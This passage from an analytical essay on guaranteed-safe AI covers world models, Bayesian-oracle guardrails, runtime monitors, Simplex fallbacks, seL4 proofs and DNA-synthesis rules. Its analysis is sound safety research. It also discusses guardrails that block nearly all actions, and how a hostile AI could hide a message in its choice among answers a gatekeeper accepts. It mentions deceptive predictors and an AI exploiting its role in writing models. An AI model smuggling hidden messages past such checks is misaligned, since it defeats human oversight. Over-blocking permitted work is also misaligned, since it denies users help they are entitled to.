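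Hatfield-Dodds finds it laughable to claim that anyone can build such models to be both sound and non-vacuous. How hard it is depends on the subject. A car's designers can safely assume that no pedestrian moves faster than the fastest sprinter. But if the car must also allow for every pedestrian stepping off the kerb at that speed, it can hardly drive down a busy street. The only obviously sound model of how a chatbot's message affects its reader is that the reader might do anything, and under that model no message is provably safe. Supporters have conceded much of this. They recommend the approach for well-understood, non-chaotic systems, such as power grids and supply chains, and do not propose it for chatbots.

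There is also a theoretical limit on avoiding both errors at once. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (2026) studies *guards*, which are programs that block a language model's forbidden outputs. It proves that, if the model can produce any finite string, a guard can block every forbidden output and pass every permitted one only if some algorithm can decide which outputs break the policy. For some precisely defined policies, no such algorithm exists. The theorem has limited practical importance because a system with a maximum output length has only finitely many outputs, which a lookup table could in principle sort. The paper's warning that blocking too much creates its own risks is more useful in practice, since a medical system that withholds a correct warning can hurt someone.

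### Chance and ignorance

A world model can represent uncertainty about the future in two ways. A *probabilistic* model assigns a probability to each outcome. A *nondeterministic* model lists the possible outcomes without probabilities, so the verifier has to show that all of them are safe.

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend nondeterminism for modelling people. They doubt that anyone could write an accurate, readable model of human behaviour, and note that such a model would itself amount to a general AI. Platzer uses nondeterminism for other drivers, since it is hard to know what the car in front will do. He also uses it deliberately for the controller he is verifying. His model lets the car either accelerate or brake wherever both are safe, without describing how gear, speed and passenger comfort affect the choice. This makes the model simpler, and the proof covers every controller that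 chooses among the permitted actions, including a machine-learned one.

*Imprecise probability*, the approach in Dalrymple and colleagues' formal definition, combines the two by using a set of distributions. Suppose two thermometers each give a wrong reading at most once in a thousand times. If their errors are independent, both are wrong together at most once in a million times. But they may share a power supply, and nobody has measured how often they fail together. The set of distributions that fit the known facts therefore includes one in which they always fail together. A cautious verifier works from the worst distribution in the set, so it can certify only that both are wrong together at most once in a thousand times. Economists call this kind of ignorance, where people have no basis for odds, *Knightian* uncertainty, after Frank Knight.

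The mathematics of such models is still being developed. In *Safeguarded AI*, the plan for a British government research programme she directs, Ammann says the range of what engineers should learn to model and verify extends beyond ordinary probabilistic models to imprecise probability. As of May 2026, the programme was still looking for a common language for writing these models.

### Six grades of world model

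Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting a world model from 0 to 5:

- Level 0: no explicit model. The assumptions lie unstated in the training data and the design.
- Level 1: a trained simulator that nobody can read.
- Level 2: a learned system that generates causal models, which people test by checking that it gives enough credence to models from the scientific literature.
- Level 3: probabilistic causal models, perhaps drafted by machine, that human experts have audited in full.
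- Level 4: models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics.
- Level 5: no world model, because the specification holds in every possible world.

The scale ranks each option by how much safety it would give if it succeeded, not by how likely it is to succeed. Only levels 4 and 5 provide soundness itself. Level 5 suits a claim such as "the controller never crashes, whatever readings arrive", but it cannot cover the tank's requirement, because in some possible world the liquid heats itself.

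As an example of Level 4, if the tank holds 10 litres of water and has a 2-kilowatt heater, and each step lasts a minute, the heater delivers 120 kilojoules per step. That warms the water by about 2.9 degrees, so physics supports the cap of 3. But this calculation assumes 10 litres. If half the water leaks out, the same heater warms the rest by about 5.7 degrees per step. Dalrymple and colleagues make the same point about physics in general, noting that whether a molecule is poisonous depends on facts about human cells that no law of physics supplies and that must come from observation. Their most ambitious plan is to build large models out of smaller verified ones, much as scientists treat a fluid as molecules and molecules as atoms. They expect this to take an immense amount of computation.

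Further down the scale, a model can be accurate without giving any bound on its error. Google DeepMind trained a table-tennis robot in a simulation that used three extra springs to imitate the soft rubber of the bat. The robot could beat most people, but nobody has certified how much the springs' behavior can differ from that of real rubber. One system can combine several levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it. Any guarantee that depends on both is only as reliable as the looser models.

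Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that if AI is dangerous at all, accurate enough world models must be possible, because an AI that reliably carries out complicated plans must be able to predict their results. This is a fair answer to anyone who calls the world too chaotic to model, but it does not show that people could read such a model or that the model would be sound. Predictions that are usually right can be enough for a plan to work well, but not for a safety bound, which also has to hold in unusual cases.

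### How risk builds up over time

Suppose a world model has at most a 0.001 chance of being wrong at each step. Over 10 steps, the chance that it is wrong at least once is at most the sum, 1%. Over 1,000 steps the sum is 100%, so the bound guarantees nothing. Dalrymple and colleagues use a slightly tighter bound. If the chance of a first error is at most ε at each step, a policy proved safe in the model stays safe in the world for n steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001 and n = 1,000, that is about 37%, which is still a weak guarantee. At one step per minute, the tank reaches 1,000 steps in about 17 hours. To keep the sum at 1% for a year, the chance of error per step would have to be below about one in 50 million.

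The tank's original proof has no such problem, because the same argument covers every step. But the proof relies on a fresh sensor reading at each step. If the controller had to plan ten steps ahead without new readings, the model would allow a rise of up to 30 degrees, and safe plans would have to be very cautious. So a guarantee can last indefinitely if each step restores the conditions for the next one and W stays true throughout, but it weakens over time if each step adds a new risk.

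This helps to explain the proposal to approve an AI for a limited period and then verify it again. At each renewal, the verifier starts from the measured state of the world instead of everything that might have happened since the first day, and the engineers can correct the model with what they have learned. Shortening the period without these updates would not reduce the summed risk, which is the same for a hundred periods of 10 steps as for one period of 1,000.

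Short periods also create a danger, because a plan can be harmless until the period ends and do its damage afterwards. Suppose the tank's heating element stays hot for two steps after it switches off. A plan could end its period at 49 degrees with the element still hot, and by then no decision could keep the tank under 50. So each proof has to show that the system stays safe during the period and ends in a state from which a simple backup controller can keep it safe.

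### The Bayesian oracle

A model that nobody can write by hand has to be learned from data, and learned models are often confidently wrong in unfamiliar situations. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) looks for a way to bound the risk of an action when the true theory of the world is unknown. The paper assumes that the true theory is one of a set of candidates. Most of the candidates may be wrong about an action, so following the majority isn't reliable. Following the most pessimistic candidate is always safe, but in a large set, at least one candidate will predict harm from any action. The paper's solution is to follow the most pessimistic candidate among those that fit the data reasonably well.

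The method starts with a list of theories and a *prior*, the probability of each theory before any data arrive. Bayes' rule turns the prior into a *posterior*, the probability of each theory given the data. Each theory gives a probability that a proposed action causes harm. The method ranks the theories by posterior and keeps a theory if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the sum of its own posterior and those of all the theories ranked above it. The estimate is the highest harm probability among the theories kept, and a guardrail blocks the action if the estimate is over some limit.

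For example, suppose four theories have posteriors of 70%, 20%, 6% and 4%, and give the chance of harm as 0.1%, 1%, 2% and 60% respectively. With α = 0.1, only the first two remain, and the estimate is 1%. With α = 0.01, all four remain, and the estimate is 60%. The ordinary Bayesian average is about 2.8%. If the limit is 5%, the action is allowed under the average but blocked under α = 0.01.

By the theorem, this caution is enough if α is smaller than δ × p, where p is the prior probability of the true theory. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the estimate, for any action at any time. The proof uses the fact that, as data arrive, the reciprocal of the true theory's posterior does not grow on average. The chance that it ever grows by a factor of 1/δ is therefore at most δ. If it never does, the posterior stays above δ × p, and so above α. The true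 theory is then never excluded, and the maximum includes its harm probability.

The result doesn't require independent samples or a stable environment, but the true theory has to be on the list with a prior above zero, and whoever chooses α has to know roughly how large that prior is. This is a form of soundness, since a list that contains the truth is an overapproximation of the world. If the truth is missing, the posterior concentrates on the theories that fit the data best, all of which may fail to predict the danger. The theorem also assumes exact posteriors, which usually take far too much computation. Although developers don't need to write down a definition of harm, somebody has to supply data that carry information about it, a task Bengio and colleagues leave to future work.

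A further difficulty is that one theory might predict when harm happens, and another when the instruments record it. The two theories agree while the instruments work, so data from that period cannot show which is right. If the guardrail retains both, and the true theory counts tampering with the instruments as harmful, the guardrail can block the first attempt at tampering. This protection is useful, but it depends on a judgement about harm that the data cannot supply.

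The paper's experiment shows the trade-off between safety and usefulness. An agent chooses among ten actions for up to 25 steps and collects rewards, but any reward above a threshold causes an explosion and ends the episode. The reward of each action depends on a hidden string of ten bits, so there are 1,024 theories. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, explosions were frequent when α was near 1. When α was near 0, the guardrail blocked almost every action, so the agent was safe but earned little. At intermediate values, the guardrail did about as well as the simple Bayesian average. With a uniform prior over the 1,024 theories, the theorem gives 95% confidence only if α is below about 0.00005, which is in the range where the guardrail blocks almost every action.

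Even a guardrail that used the true theory failed to prevent many explosions when it allowed a 10% chance of harm per action. If every action carried that risk, the chance of an explosion within 25 steps would be about 93%.

### Work since 2024

Bengio and his co-authors listed six open problems, including excessive caution and errors in the learned estimates. Both have since received attention.

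In *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) describe a cautious agent. Its actual rewards lie between 0 and 1, but its prior allows for a large loss, −L. After a run of high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new, so it avoids unfamiliar situations. When the value it expects falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor, such as a human operator, takes over. The mentor also takes over at random, with a probability that falls from 10% at step 1,000 to 1% at step 1,000,000, so that the agent can learn from good behaviour. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent comes to do about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. They also prove that the agent never causes an event with a short computable description unless a mentor has already caused it.

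This improves on a guardrail that blocks nearly everything. Nobody has to define harm, because the agent avoids novelty in general. But a harm with no short description can still occur, and the agent may repeat whatever its mentors have done. The proof again assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer can run exactly.

Another line of work builds more directly on the oracle idea. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI", which would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. It would hold many theories at once and favour those that are simple and fit the data. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) analysed the design's predictor, a network trained to approximate the Bayesian posterior. A guardrail withholds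 an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with withholding it.

Their theorem concerns the risk that training produces a dangerous predictor by accident:

probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

Here R is the largest share of dangerous predictors among all those with about the same training error, and C is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the bound would be one in a million. The paper argues that R is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes, and that C is small because training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world. Both arguments are plausible, but the paper does not measure either number for a real network.

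The 2026 theorem also bounds a different quantity from the 2024 one. The earlier result bounds harm under the true theory, provided that theory is on the list. The later one bounds harm as estimated under the posterior, and the paper states that its theorems do not settle whether the posterior reflects the relevant hazards. Honest mistakes from too little data are outside its scope. An honest predictor at the Thule radar station could still have reported missiles if its data contained no moonrise. The work addresses deceptive or goal-seeking predictors, which are a serious problem, but it does not narrow the model gap.

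### Checking the model while the system runs

Runtime monitors address the model gap by checking whether the proof's assumptions, W, still hold. Hatfield-Dodds thinks monitoring is an excellent idea, but says it would be entirely pointless if there really were a guarantee. He is right about promises of unconditional safety, but a proof guarantees R only if W holds, so monitoring W is still useful. In the bound e + hd, a monitor can reduce h, the chance that a broken assumption leads to harm.

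*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a study of safety rules for self-driving cars, explains how a monitor connects the proof to the real machine. Before the car drives, engineers prove that every state the model can reach from a permitted starting point is safe. On the road, the monitor checks whether the model allows the step from one measured state to the next. If it does, the model can reach the new state, so the proof covers it.

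Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, explain why a monitor for a physical system has to act before the requirement is violated. An alarm that sounds when the tank passes 50 degrees comes too late. A program that detects an error can often stop and try something else, but a car that is one foot from another car cannot go back and brake sooner. Its monitor could instead check that the gap is always longer than the car's stopping distance at its present speed. Mitsch and Platzer derive the monitor's conditions from the verified model by a further proof, so that the monitor doesn't overlook an assumption that the safety proof needs.

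For the tank, W allows a true rise of up to 3 degrees per step and a sensor error of up to 1 degree in each reading, so two successive readings can differ by up to 5 degrees. A monitor should raise the alarm at any larger rise. Suppose half the water has leaked out overnight, and the heater now warms the rest by 5.7 degrees per step. The monitor may miss this after one step, because sensor errors could reduce the measured rise to 3.7 degrees. Over two steps, the readings must rise by at least 9.4 degrees, but W allows only 8. If the tank starts the morning at 20 degrees, the alarm comes by 32 degrees, in plenty of time.

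If the leak happens suddenly when the water is at 46.9 degrees and the sensor reads 45.9, the heater stays on and the tank reaches 52.6 within one step. The monitor detects the fault at the next reading, after the tank has overheated. Mitsch and Platzer prove two theorems, one for each of these two kinds of fault. A bad decision by the controller is always recoverable, because the monitor can replace the decision before it takes effect. A departure from the model shows only in its physical effects, so the monitor detects it only at the end, whereas the recovery theorem for that case has the backup controller step in at the start.

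So designers should build sudden changes into the proof and leave gradual ones to the monitor. To protect the tank against a sudden leak of half its water, they could assume a rise of 6 degrees and switch the heater off at 43. For slow changes, such as scale on the heating element, they can keep the narrower model and rely on the monitor to warn them, if the change shows up in the readings. Mitsch and Platzer point out that a model's accuracy often depends on quantities that nobody can measure directly, so the monitor has to infer them from other quantities over time.

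Wrong probabilities are hard to catch for a different reason. If W puts the chance of some failure at one in a million per step and the real chance is one in a thousand, the monitor detects nothing unusual until the first failure, on average about a thousand steps later. If that failure is itself the accident, the warning comes too late. A monitor also cannot undo an irreversible action, such as a laboratory shipping a dangerous DNA sequence or an AI publishing a secret, though it can stop the next one. For actions like these, the model has to be sound before the gatekeeper allows the first one.

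## Narrow safety properties and layered specifications

A sound world model covers everything that can happen, but someone still has to specify which outcomes are unacceptable. Critics doubt that anyone can write down all the harms people care about. Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI mostly agree, and they have two ways to narrow the task. Designers can specify a few states that one system must never enter and leave the rest of human values out of the proof. They can also layer specifications, so that people judge a short property at the top and machines check everything beneath it.

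### States to avoid and states to reach

Supporters suggest treating many tasks as *reach-avoid* problems, in which a system must reach a goal without entering a forbidden state. For example, the tank might have to reach 45 degrees and never exceed 50. The current W and S guarantee only the second requirement, since a tank whose heater never came on would satisfy both W and S.

Suppose the engineers now require the heater to be on at readings under 46, and assume that it then warms the liquid by at least 1 degree per step. While the liquid is under 45 degrees, the sensor reads under 46 and the heater stays on, so a tank that starts at 20 reaches 45 within 25 steps. If the new assumption is false, the process stalls and somebody repairs the heater. The tank could overheat, however, if the heater can warm the liquid faster than the engineers assumed. They can reasonably demand proof that the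 system prevents harm such as overheating, and accept test results as evidence that it meets goals such as reaching 45 degrees.

Dalrymple and colleagues add that a system must be able to satisfy a safety specification completely. A reward can often be increased further, so an AI that maximises it always has a reason to keep going. A tank that stays under 50 fully meets its safety specification, and a colder tank scores no better. But if the AI's goal is to make a better product and hotter liquid helps, it will run the tank as close to 50 as the proof allows, and a small mistake in the boundary becomes important.

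The paper also warns about proxies, which are measurable stand-ins for things that are hard to define. By Goodhart's law, a proxy that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system optimises for the proxy. For example, an AI told to keep a thermometer's reading low could cool only the thermometer.

The same paper grades safety specifications from 0 to 7, by how much safety each kind would give if it succeeded.

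| Level | Kind of specification | What it might be for a self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | "Drive" |
| 1 | A pool of human judges follows its intuitions | Test passengers rate the rides |
| 2 | Natural language, which an opaque AI interprets | "Drive considerately", as a language model understands it |
| 3 | Hand-written formal rules for limited properties | Never exceed the speed limit |
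| 4 | Formal logic that uses neural networks for some concepts | Never hit anything that a network classes as a pedestrian |
| 5 | Many parts, which AI writes and people audit | An AI-drafted traffic code that engineers have checked |
| 6 | Hand-written formal rules for comprehensive properties | A full definition of harm to road users |
| 7 | Everything people might want, in all contexts | The same for every other human concern |

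Narrow specifications are at level 3. They rank fairly low because they offer limited protection (a speed limit prevents only some crashes), but engineers already write them for robots, drones and medical devices. A level 4 specification covers more, but if the car's neural network classifies a cyclist as a shadow, the car can hit the cyclist and still satisfy the specification.

Designers can sometimes avoid this by specifying the behaviour of the whole system. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but an engineer can require the car to keep a certain distance from every solid object. That specification contains no neural network. The network's mistakes become part of the world model, which has to account for how often the car's cameras miss an object. This is an improvement because engineers can measure that rate, but it doesn't remove the difficulty.

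### Keeping a way out

A proof that covers a limited period has to show that the system ends the period in a state from which a backup controller can keep it safe. The Simplex architecture, an established design for controlling machines, applies the same condition at every step. It pairs an unverified advanced controller with a simple, verified backup. *Sandboxing Controllers for Stochastic Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes how the design confines the advanced controller to a recovery region, the set of states from which the backup can still keep the machine safe. A verified switch transfers control to the backup before the machine leaves that region.

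Proving that a backup works is hard for complicated machines. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, removed the need for that proof by checking the backup's plans while the machine runs. Each step goes as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The backup controller extends it into a sequence of commands that should bring the machine somewhere it can safely remain.
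3. A decision module uses a model of the machine to check that the whole sequence is safe, and that repeating the last command forever is safe too.
4. If the sequence passes, the module stores it and carries out the first command. If it fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the sequence it stored before.

The proof of safety is a short induction. The machine starts with a safe stored sequence. After it carries out the first command, the remaining commands are safe from the new state, and the module replaces a stored sequence only with one that has passed the check. So the machine always has a safe sequence to follow, however badly the two controllers behave, provided the decision module and the model are correct.

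Mehmood and colleagues point out that a module could trivially guarantee safety by rejecting every proposal, so they prove a second theorem, which they call transparency. The advanced controller keeps full control if three conditions hold: a safe continuation exists after each of its commands, the backup always finds one, and the module accepts every safe sequence.

For the tank, the backup sequence can simply be "off" forever. If the sensor reads 44, the liquid is at 45 degrees or less. One more step of heating brings it to at most 48 before it cools, so the module allows the heater to stay on. At a reading of 47, the liquid could reach 51, so the module rejects the command. Working this out for every reading gives almost exactly the original rule in S. With the heating element that stays hot for two steps after it switches off, however, a single "on" command can add 9 degrees, so the module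 has to reject it at any reading over 40, even if the tank is still well below its limit.

In a simulation of F-16 aircraft controlled only by neural networks, two aircraft collided. With the decision module added, fifteen aircraft crossed a circle while staying 1,500 feet apart, and ended up flying in a roundabout-like pattern that nobody had designed.

Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI like this design because it requires checking the powerful AI's commands only a step or two ahead. The fallback plan, however, has to stay safe indefinitely. Mehmood and colleagues suggest plans such as a car pulling over, a drone landing, or a group of aircraft flying in separate circles until people intervene. Circling is permanently safe only in a model that leaves out fuel. An AI that runs a power grid may have no such plan, because switching off a hospital's electricity is also harmful.

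Supporters' further claim that recoverability is easier to specify than safety is less convincing, because a recoverable state is one from which a safe plan exists, and somebody has to define "safe" first. Black-box simplex greatly reduces how much people have to trust the controllers but does very little to help them write the specification.

### Which DNA may a machine make?

Supporters and critics have argued over machines that make DNA to order, which could be misused to produce dangerous sequences. Much of their disagreement comes from having different specifications in mind.

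In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro described a future in which AI would synthesise biochemical designs only if they were "provably safe for humans". Hatfield-Dodds said this was asking for "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Other critics argued that the proof would require simulating a whole human body over several years. In 2022 one of the most advanced simulations of its kind covered 20 minutes of a single, very simple cell's life. The critics are clearly right if the specification is safety for humans in general.

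Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had not proposed an automatic system for deciding which sequences are safe. They assumed that a body such as a biosafety board would draw up an approved list, and they wanted a proof that a rogue AI could not make anything else. The argument for safety then has two premises:

- Every sequence on the list is safe.
- The machine makes only sequences on the list.

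The proof covers the second premise, which requires software that compares sequences correctly and hardware that nobody can tamper with. All the biology is in the first premise, which people have to judge themselves.

This proposal is far more credible, but it is hard to find in the wording of 2023, and it differs from what Dalrymple and colleagues, including Tegmark and Omohundro, wrote the following year. In their example, an AI must verify that the risk of harmful uses of each sequence is below a set bound. The system should reject anything that could help produce pathogens, toxic chemicals or other harmful substances, and accept sequences that promote human health. Elsewhere in the paper, they propose machines that provably cannot make *certain* pathogens, which requires only a list of forbidden sequences.

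The supporters' proposal to overapproximate, by rejecting every sequence with a feature that a virus needs to infect people, gives a fourth specification.

| Rule for the machine | What people have to get right | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Make only what is provably safe for humans | A formal definition of harm and a model of the human body | Nobody can build the model |
| Make nothing on a forbidden list | The list has to include every hazard | Unlisted hazards get through |
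| Make only what is on an approved list | Every entry has to be harmless | New research waits for approval |
| Make nothing with a feature that infection requires | Infection has to need that feature, and to be the harm that matters | The machine refuses some useful therapies |

The two lists fail differently on anything new, because a forbidden list lets it through and an approved list stops it. A machine with either list can also fail for reasons unrelated to biology. *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (Sherman, 2026) reported two weaknesses in the communication protocol of SecureDNA, which screens orders against a database of hazards.

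Supporters would recover some of the lost therapies by allowing a flagged sequence if a treatment for its effects already exists. The rule would then depend on health care as well as the sequence, because the world model would have to include whether hospitals can recognise the problem and supply the treatment in time.

*Provably Safe AI*, by Goldhaber and Omohundro, lists projects that could advance the agenda. In response, Hatfield-Dodds asked what a world model and a safety specification would look like for a biology laboratory if they had to block unsafe outcomes without blocking the research of Kevin Esvelt, a biologist who works on genetic engineering and biosecurity. None of the four rules does both. The approved list is still the most practical, because it usually fails by causing a delay, which a board can correct. But the board may struggle if AI systems design thousands of new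 sequences a day. If it hands the judging to another AI, safety depends on that AI's unproved judgment.

Much simpler objects raise the same difficulty. Goldhaber and Omohundro also proposed a mechanical lock that provably nobody can pick. Readers asked what "pick" means. It might include inserting an electronic device that looks like a key and adjusts its own shape, and presumably excludes a robot arm that takes the real key from the owner's pocket. Omohundro answered that a security claim always refers to some class of attackers. He suggested separating the part of the lock that senses the key from the part that checks it, so that attackers cannot learn anything about the correct key from the parts they can reach.

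His suggestion is a good example of a narrow specification. It doesn't list picking methods, so it also covers methods nobody has thought of, as long as the model includes every way information can leak. Hatfield-Dodds staked $10,000 against Goldhaber's $1,000 that nobody would have a verified design and three working copies of the lock by the end of 2026, or that experts would pick the lock if somebody did. Goldhaber later put his own chance of winning below 10%, because no relevant physical project had started.

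### How layers work in seL4

Narrow properties are easier to judge than broad ones, but a verified system may still need a long and detailed specification. The developers of seL4, the verified operating-system kernel, connect theirs to a few short properties. As seL4's account of the proofs explains, they link four descriptions of the system:

1. Security properties, such as integrity, which means that no program changes data without permission.
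2. An abstract specification of how the kernel behaves.
3. About 10,000 lines of verified code in the programming language C.
4. The machine code that the processor runs.

Each proof shows that one description allows nothing that the description above it forbids. For integrity, the result is a chain of inclusions:

machine-code behaviours ⊆ C behaviours ⊆ specified behaviours ⊆ behaviours that preserve integrity

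Confidentiality takes more work because it is a claim about pairs of runs. One program must observe the same thing in both runs, even if another program holds different secrets in each.

In 2009 the developers had proved only that the C code matched the specification. Anyone who wanted to know whether the specification protected programs from one another had to judge by reading it. If the specification had mistakenly let one program overwrite another's data, C code that matched it would have done so too, and the proof would still have succeeded. The later proof of integrity would have failed because of that mistake. The extra layer therefore turned a validation question, whether the detailed specification is what people want, into one a machine could check.

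*Asking the Right Question* (2026) recommends the same division of labour for overseeing AI. A person checks the short, readable part of an argument, while a formal system checks the long, mechanical part. The person's remaining job is to decide whether the right question was asked. This approach is attractive if AI produces more code than anyone can read. It also helps outsiders, since a regulator can challenge a one-sentence property without understanding the program.

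But a short property can depend on a lot of detail. Integrity forbids changes "without permission", and whoever sets up the system decides which programs have permission. If an administrator gives two supposedly isolated programs access to each other's data, the kernel will let them overwrite it, and the theorem still holds. The developers responded by adding a layer, which consists of a language for describing who may access what and a program that provably sets up the system to match the description. Somebody still has to write the description correctly, because seL4's proofs show, in the developers' words, "exactly what you have stated, not necessarily what you mean or what you want".

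Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend the layers in both directions. At the bottom, their proof-checking chips would also detect tampering, since verified software can still be attacked through its hardware. Further up, "meta-contracts" would govern how people create and change the other rules, for instance by setting a voting procedure. The highest of these might encode basic human values that every rule below must satisfy. A top layer like that resembles a level 7 specification, which the narrow approach was supposed to avoid, and is no longer a short property that people can easily judge.

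### A stuck sensor

Engineers could verify the tank's controller in layers too, by proving that the machine code implements the C code, that the C code implements S, and that S and W together imply that the tank never exceeds 50 degrees. The tank could still exceed 50 degrees if the sensor jammed at a reading of 40.

At every step the machine code receives a reading of 40 and keeps the heater on, as the C code and S both require. If the liquid was at 40 degrees when the sensor jammed, it can reach 52 degrees four steps later. As with the sensor that read 5 degrees low, all the proofs are still valid and only W is false.

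The engineers could also have made a worse mistake in the top-level requirement. The sensor reading is the only temperature the software handles, so they might naturally have written "the measured temperature never exceeds 50". That requirement would still be satisfied if the tank overheated while the sensor was stuck at 40.

More layers would not have exposed either mistake. Each proof compares one description with another, and people wrote all the descriptions assuming the sensor worked. A verified processor would only have carried out the same commands more reliably. Jammed or faulty sensors are an ordinary hazard, and one contributed to the crashes involving MCAS, the flight-control software on Boeing's 737 MAX. seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* states that some assumptions about the physical world always remain and that engineers have to validate them by other means. The seL4 proofs assume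 that the hardware works and that about 340 lines of low-level code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct.

Hazard analysis can find the problem if somebody asks what happens when the sensor jams. The engineers might then add a second thermometer or use the assumption that the heater adds at least 1 degree per step. After three steps with the heater on, the liquid must be at least 3 degrees warmer. Each reading can be wrong by up to 1 degree, so the readings must have risen by at least 1. If the reading hasn't changed over those three steps, it contradicts W, and a runtime monitor can switch the heater off.

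If the sensor jams at 40 or lower, the monitor acts in time, because the liquid starts at 41 degrees or less and gains at most 9. If the sensor jams at 45, the liquid could be at 55 by the time the monitor acts. So an assumption the engineers added only to show that the process would work also gives them some protection against a broken sensor, but they still need the second thermometer.

### Comparing two specifications

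Another way to look for mistakes is to write the specification twice and search for cases where the versions disagree. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that AI could generate such cases, propose new specifications and criticise existing ones. Such cases are useful because people often find a concrete case easier to judge than a formula. Smith's programmer, for example, saw what was wrong with the factoring specification only when the program returned 1 and 14.

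Suppose one engineer writes that the *reading* never exceeds 50, and another that the *liquid* never exceeds 50. A computer can search for a situation that satisfies the first version and violates the second. Under W, it will quickly find one, such as a reading of 49.5 when the liquid is at 50.5. It will not find the jammed sensor, because W rules that out. The example may prompt an engineer to ask what else could make the reading differ from the temperature, but the engineer has to think of the answer.

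The comparison also can't reveal an omission that both versions share. De Millo and colleagues' warning about independence applies strongly here, since an AI that writes both versions is likely to overlook the same things in each. Supporters don't want to automate the work fully, partly because a hostile AI could exploit its role in writing the models. They would use narrower AI systems to assist human experts, who would audit the result.

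### Is a narrow guarantee enough?

As supporters narrow their claims, the claims become easier to believe but cover less of the danger that motivated them. Critics object that supporters use well-understood, closed domains to show that the approach is feasible, but say it matters because we need to control current or near-future general AI. Different supporters often make these two arguments, but the proposal works only if both are true of the same systems.

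Supporters of guaranteed-safe AI exclude many problems that depend on what individual people do. They also exclude chatbots, because natural language is too open for a formal definition of safety. Yet they intend the approach for AI systems that may be unsafe to talk to because they could exploit human psychology. One critic asked how anybody would write a specification to prevent that. He suspected the solution was either not to build such systems or to restrict them to tasks where people can verify that an answer is correct and unique.

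Supporters propose something like this restriction. If an AI has to prove that its answer is the only correct one, its only choice is whether to reply, so it can pass on at most one bit of hidden information. But if 1,024 different heating schedules would pass the gatekeeper, the AI can hide a 10-bit message in its choice of schedule. The designers could remove that freedom by asking for the cheapest schedule and fixing a rule for ties, or they could limit the number of bits.

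The defence is sound but restrictive. Even one bit per question adds up to 1,000 bits over 1,000 questions, and few valuable tasks have only one good answer. There are many good ways to write a program or plan a research project, for example. The critic asked what fraction of economically valuable work would qualify, and the usefulness of the restriction depends heavily on that fraction.

Supporters argue more convincingly that narrow guarantees matter because they can add up. Verified controls on power, water and communications would limit the damage that any hostile AI or person could do. Critics reply that better computer security is welcome but is not a plan for AI safety. They somewhat underrate security, because anyone who steals a copy of a powerful model can ignore every precaution its developer took. Still, a hostile AI might build its own equipment outside the protected systems.

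Even sympathetic specialists describe these guarantees as partial. Omohundro has written that engineers can already verify a self-driving car's software, operating system and chips, but that the AI and its social surroundings are harder. *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety* compares a verified module to solid cheddar in a system that is otherwise Swiss cheese.

Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, focuses on a more limited goal than the safety of DNA. He wants powerful neural networks to write formally verified programs that people would use in place of the networks. His team is applying the idea to the messaging app Signal. A messaging app has a much narrower job than a general AI, so people have a realistic chance of specifying it well. But Hatfield-Dodds objects that AI tools don't stay tools, because anyone can ask one which action would be best, pass the answer to a robot,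 and repeat.

A narrow guarantee doesn't bind people who choose to work without it. To address this, Tegmark and Omohundro proposed in 2023 that their proof-checking chips become a worldwide standard. But if the chips must run only safe programs, somebody has to specify safety for every program in the world, which makes the specification broad again. Chips could instead enforce a narrow rule, such as a time limit, a permitted location or a remote off-switch, all of which Dalrymple and colleagues consider relatively easy to specify. These rules need no definition of harm, but they restrict only where and for how long an AI can run, not what it does while running.

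## Accident records: failures traced to requirements, not code

Aircraft makers have worked with narrow safety requirements for decades, and investigators have studied the crashes that happened anyway. Bloomfield and Rushby base much of their criticism of guaranteed-safe AI on this history. They argue that the industry learned long ago how to check that software meets its specification, and that modern aircraft crash because of mistakes in the requirements.

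### Eight steps

Their simplified outline of how engineers build a critical system, with an autopilot as the main example, runs as follows:

1. Describe the environment: the aeroplane, the aerodynamics, the weather, the people involved, and the sensors, including how and how often each one fails.
2. Write the system requirements, which are the effects the system should have on that environment, such as keeping the altitude within some range.
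3. Do a hazard analysis, which might identify a danger such as the nose pitching down when nobody commanded it.
4. Write the safety requirements, including acceptable failure rates. In civil aviation, no single fault may cause a catastrophe.
5. Validate the requirements, by checking that they eliminate or reduce every hazard.
6. Write the system specification, which sets out how the system will work.
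7. Build the system and verify it.
8. Put together an *assurance case*, a structured argument that all this work justifies calling the system safe. A regulator can use it to decide whether the aircraft may carry passengers.

Engineers repeat these steps many times. If they add a fire-suppression system to protect the electronics, they also have to ask what happens when that system fails. A programmer who notices something dangerous while writing the code reports it to the systems engineers, who may add a hazard to the list and revalidate the requirements.

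Bloomfield and Rushby find three steps, 1, 4 and 7, in guaranteed-safe AI. They want it to include hazard analysis, requirements validation and an explicit assurance case as well. They are more critical of the corporate and national AI safety frameworks they examined, none of which mentioned such topics. They treat guaranteed-safe AI as a partial exception.

### Aircraft

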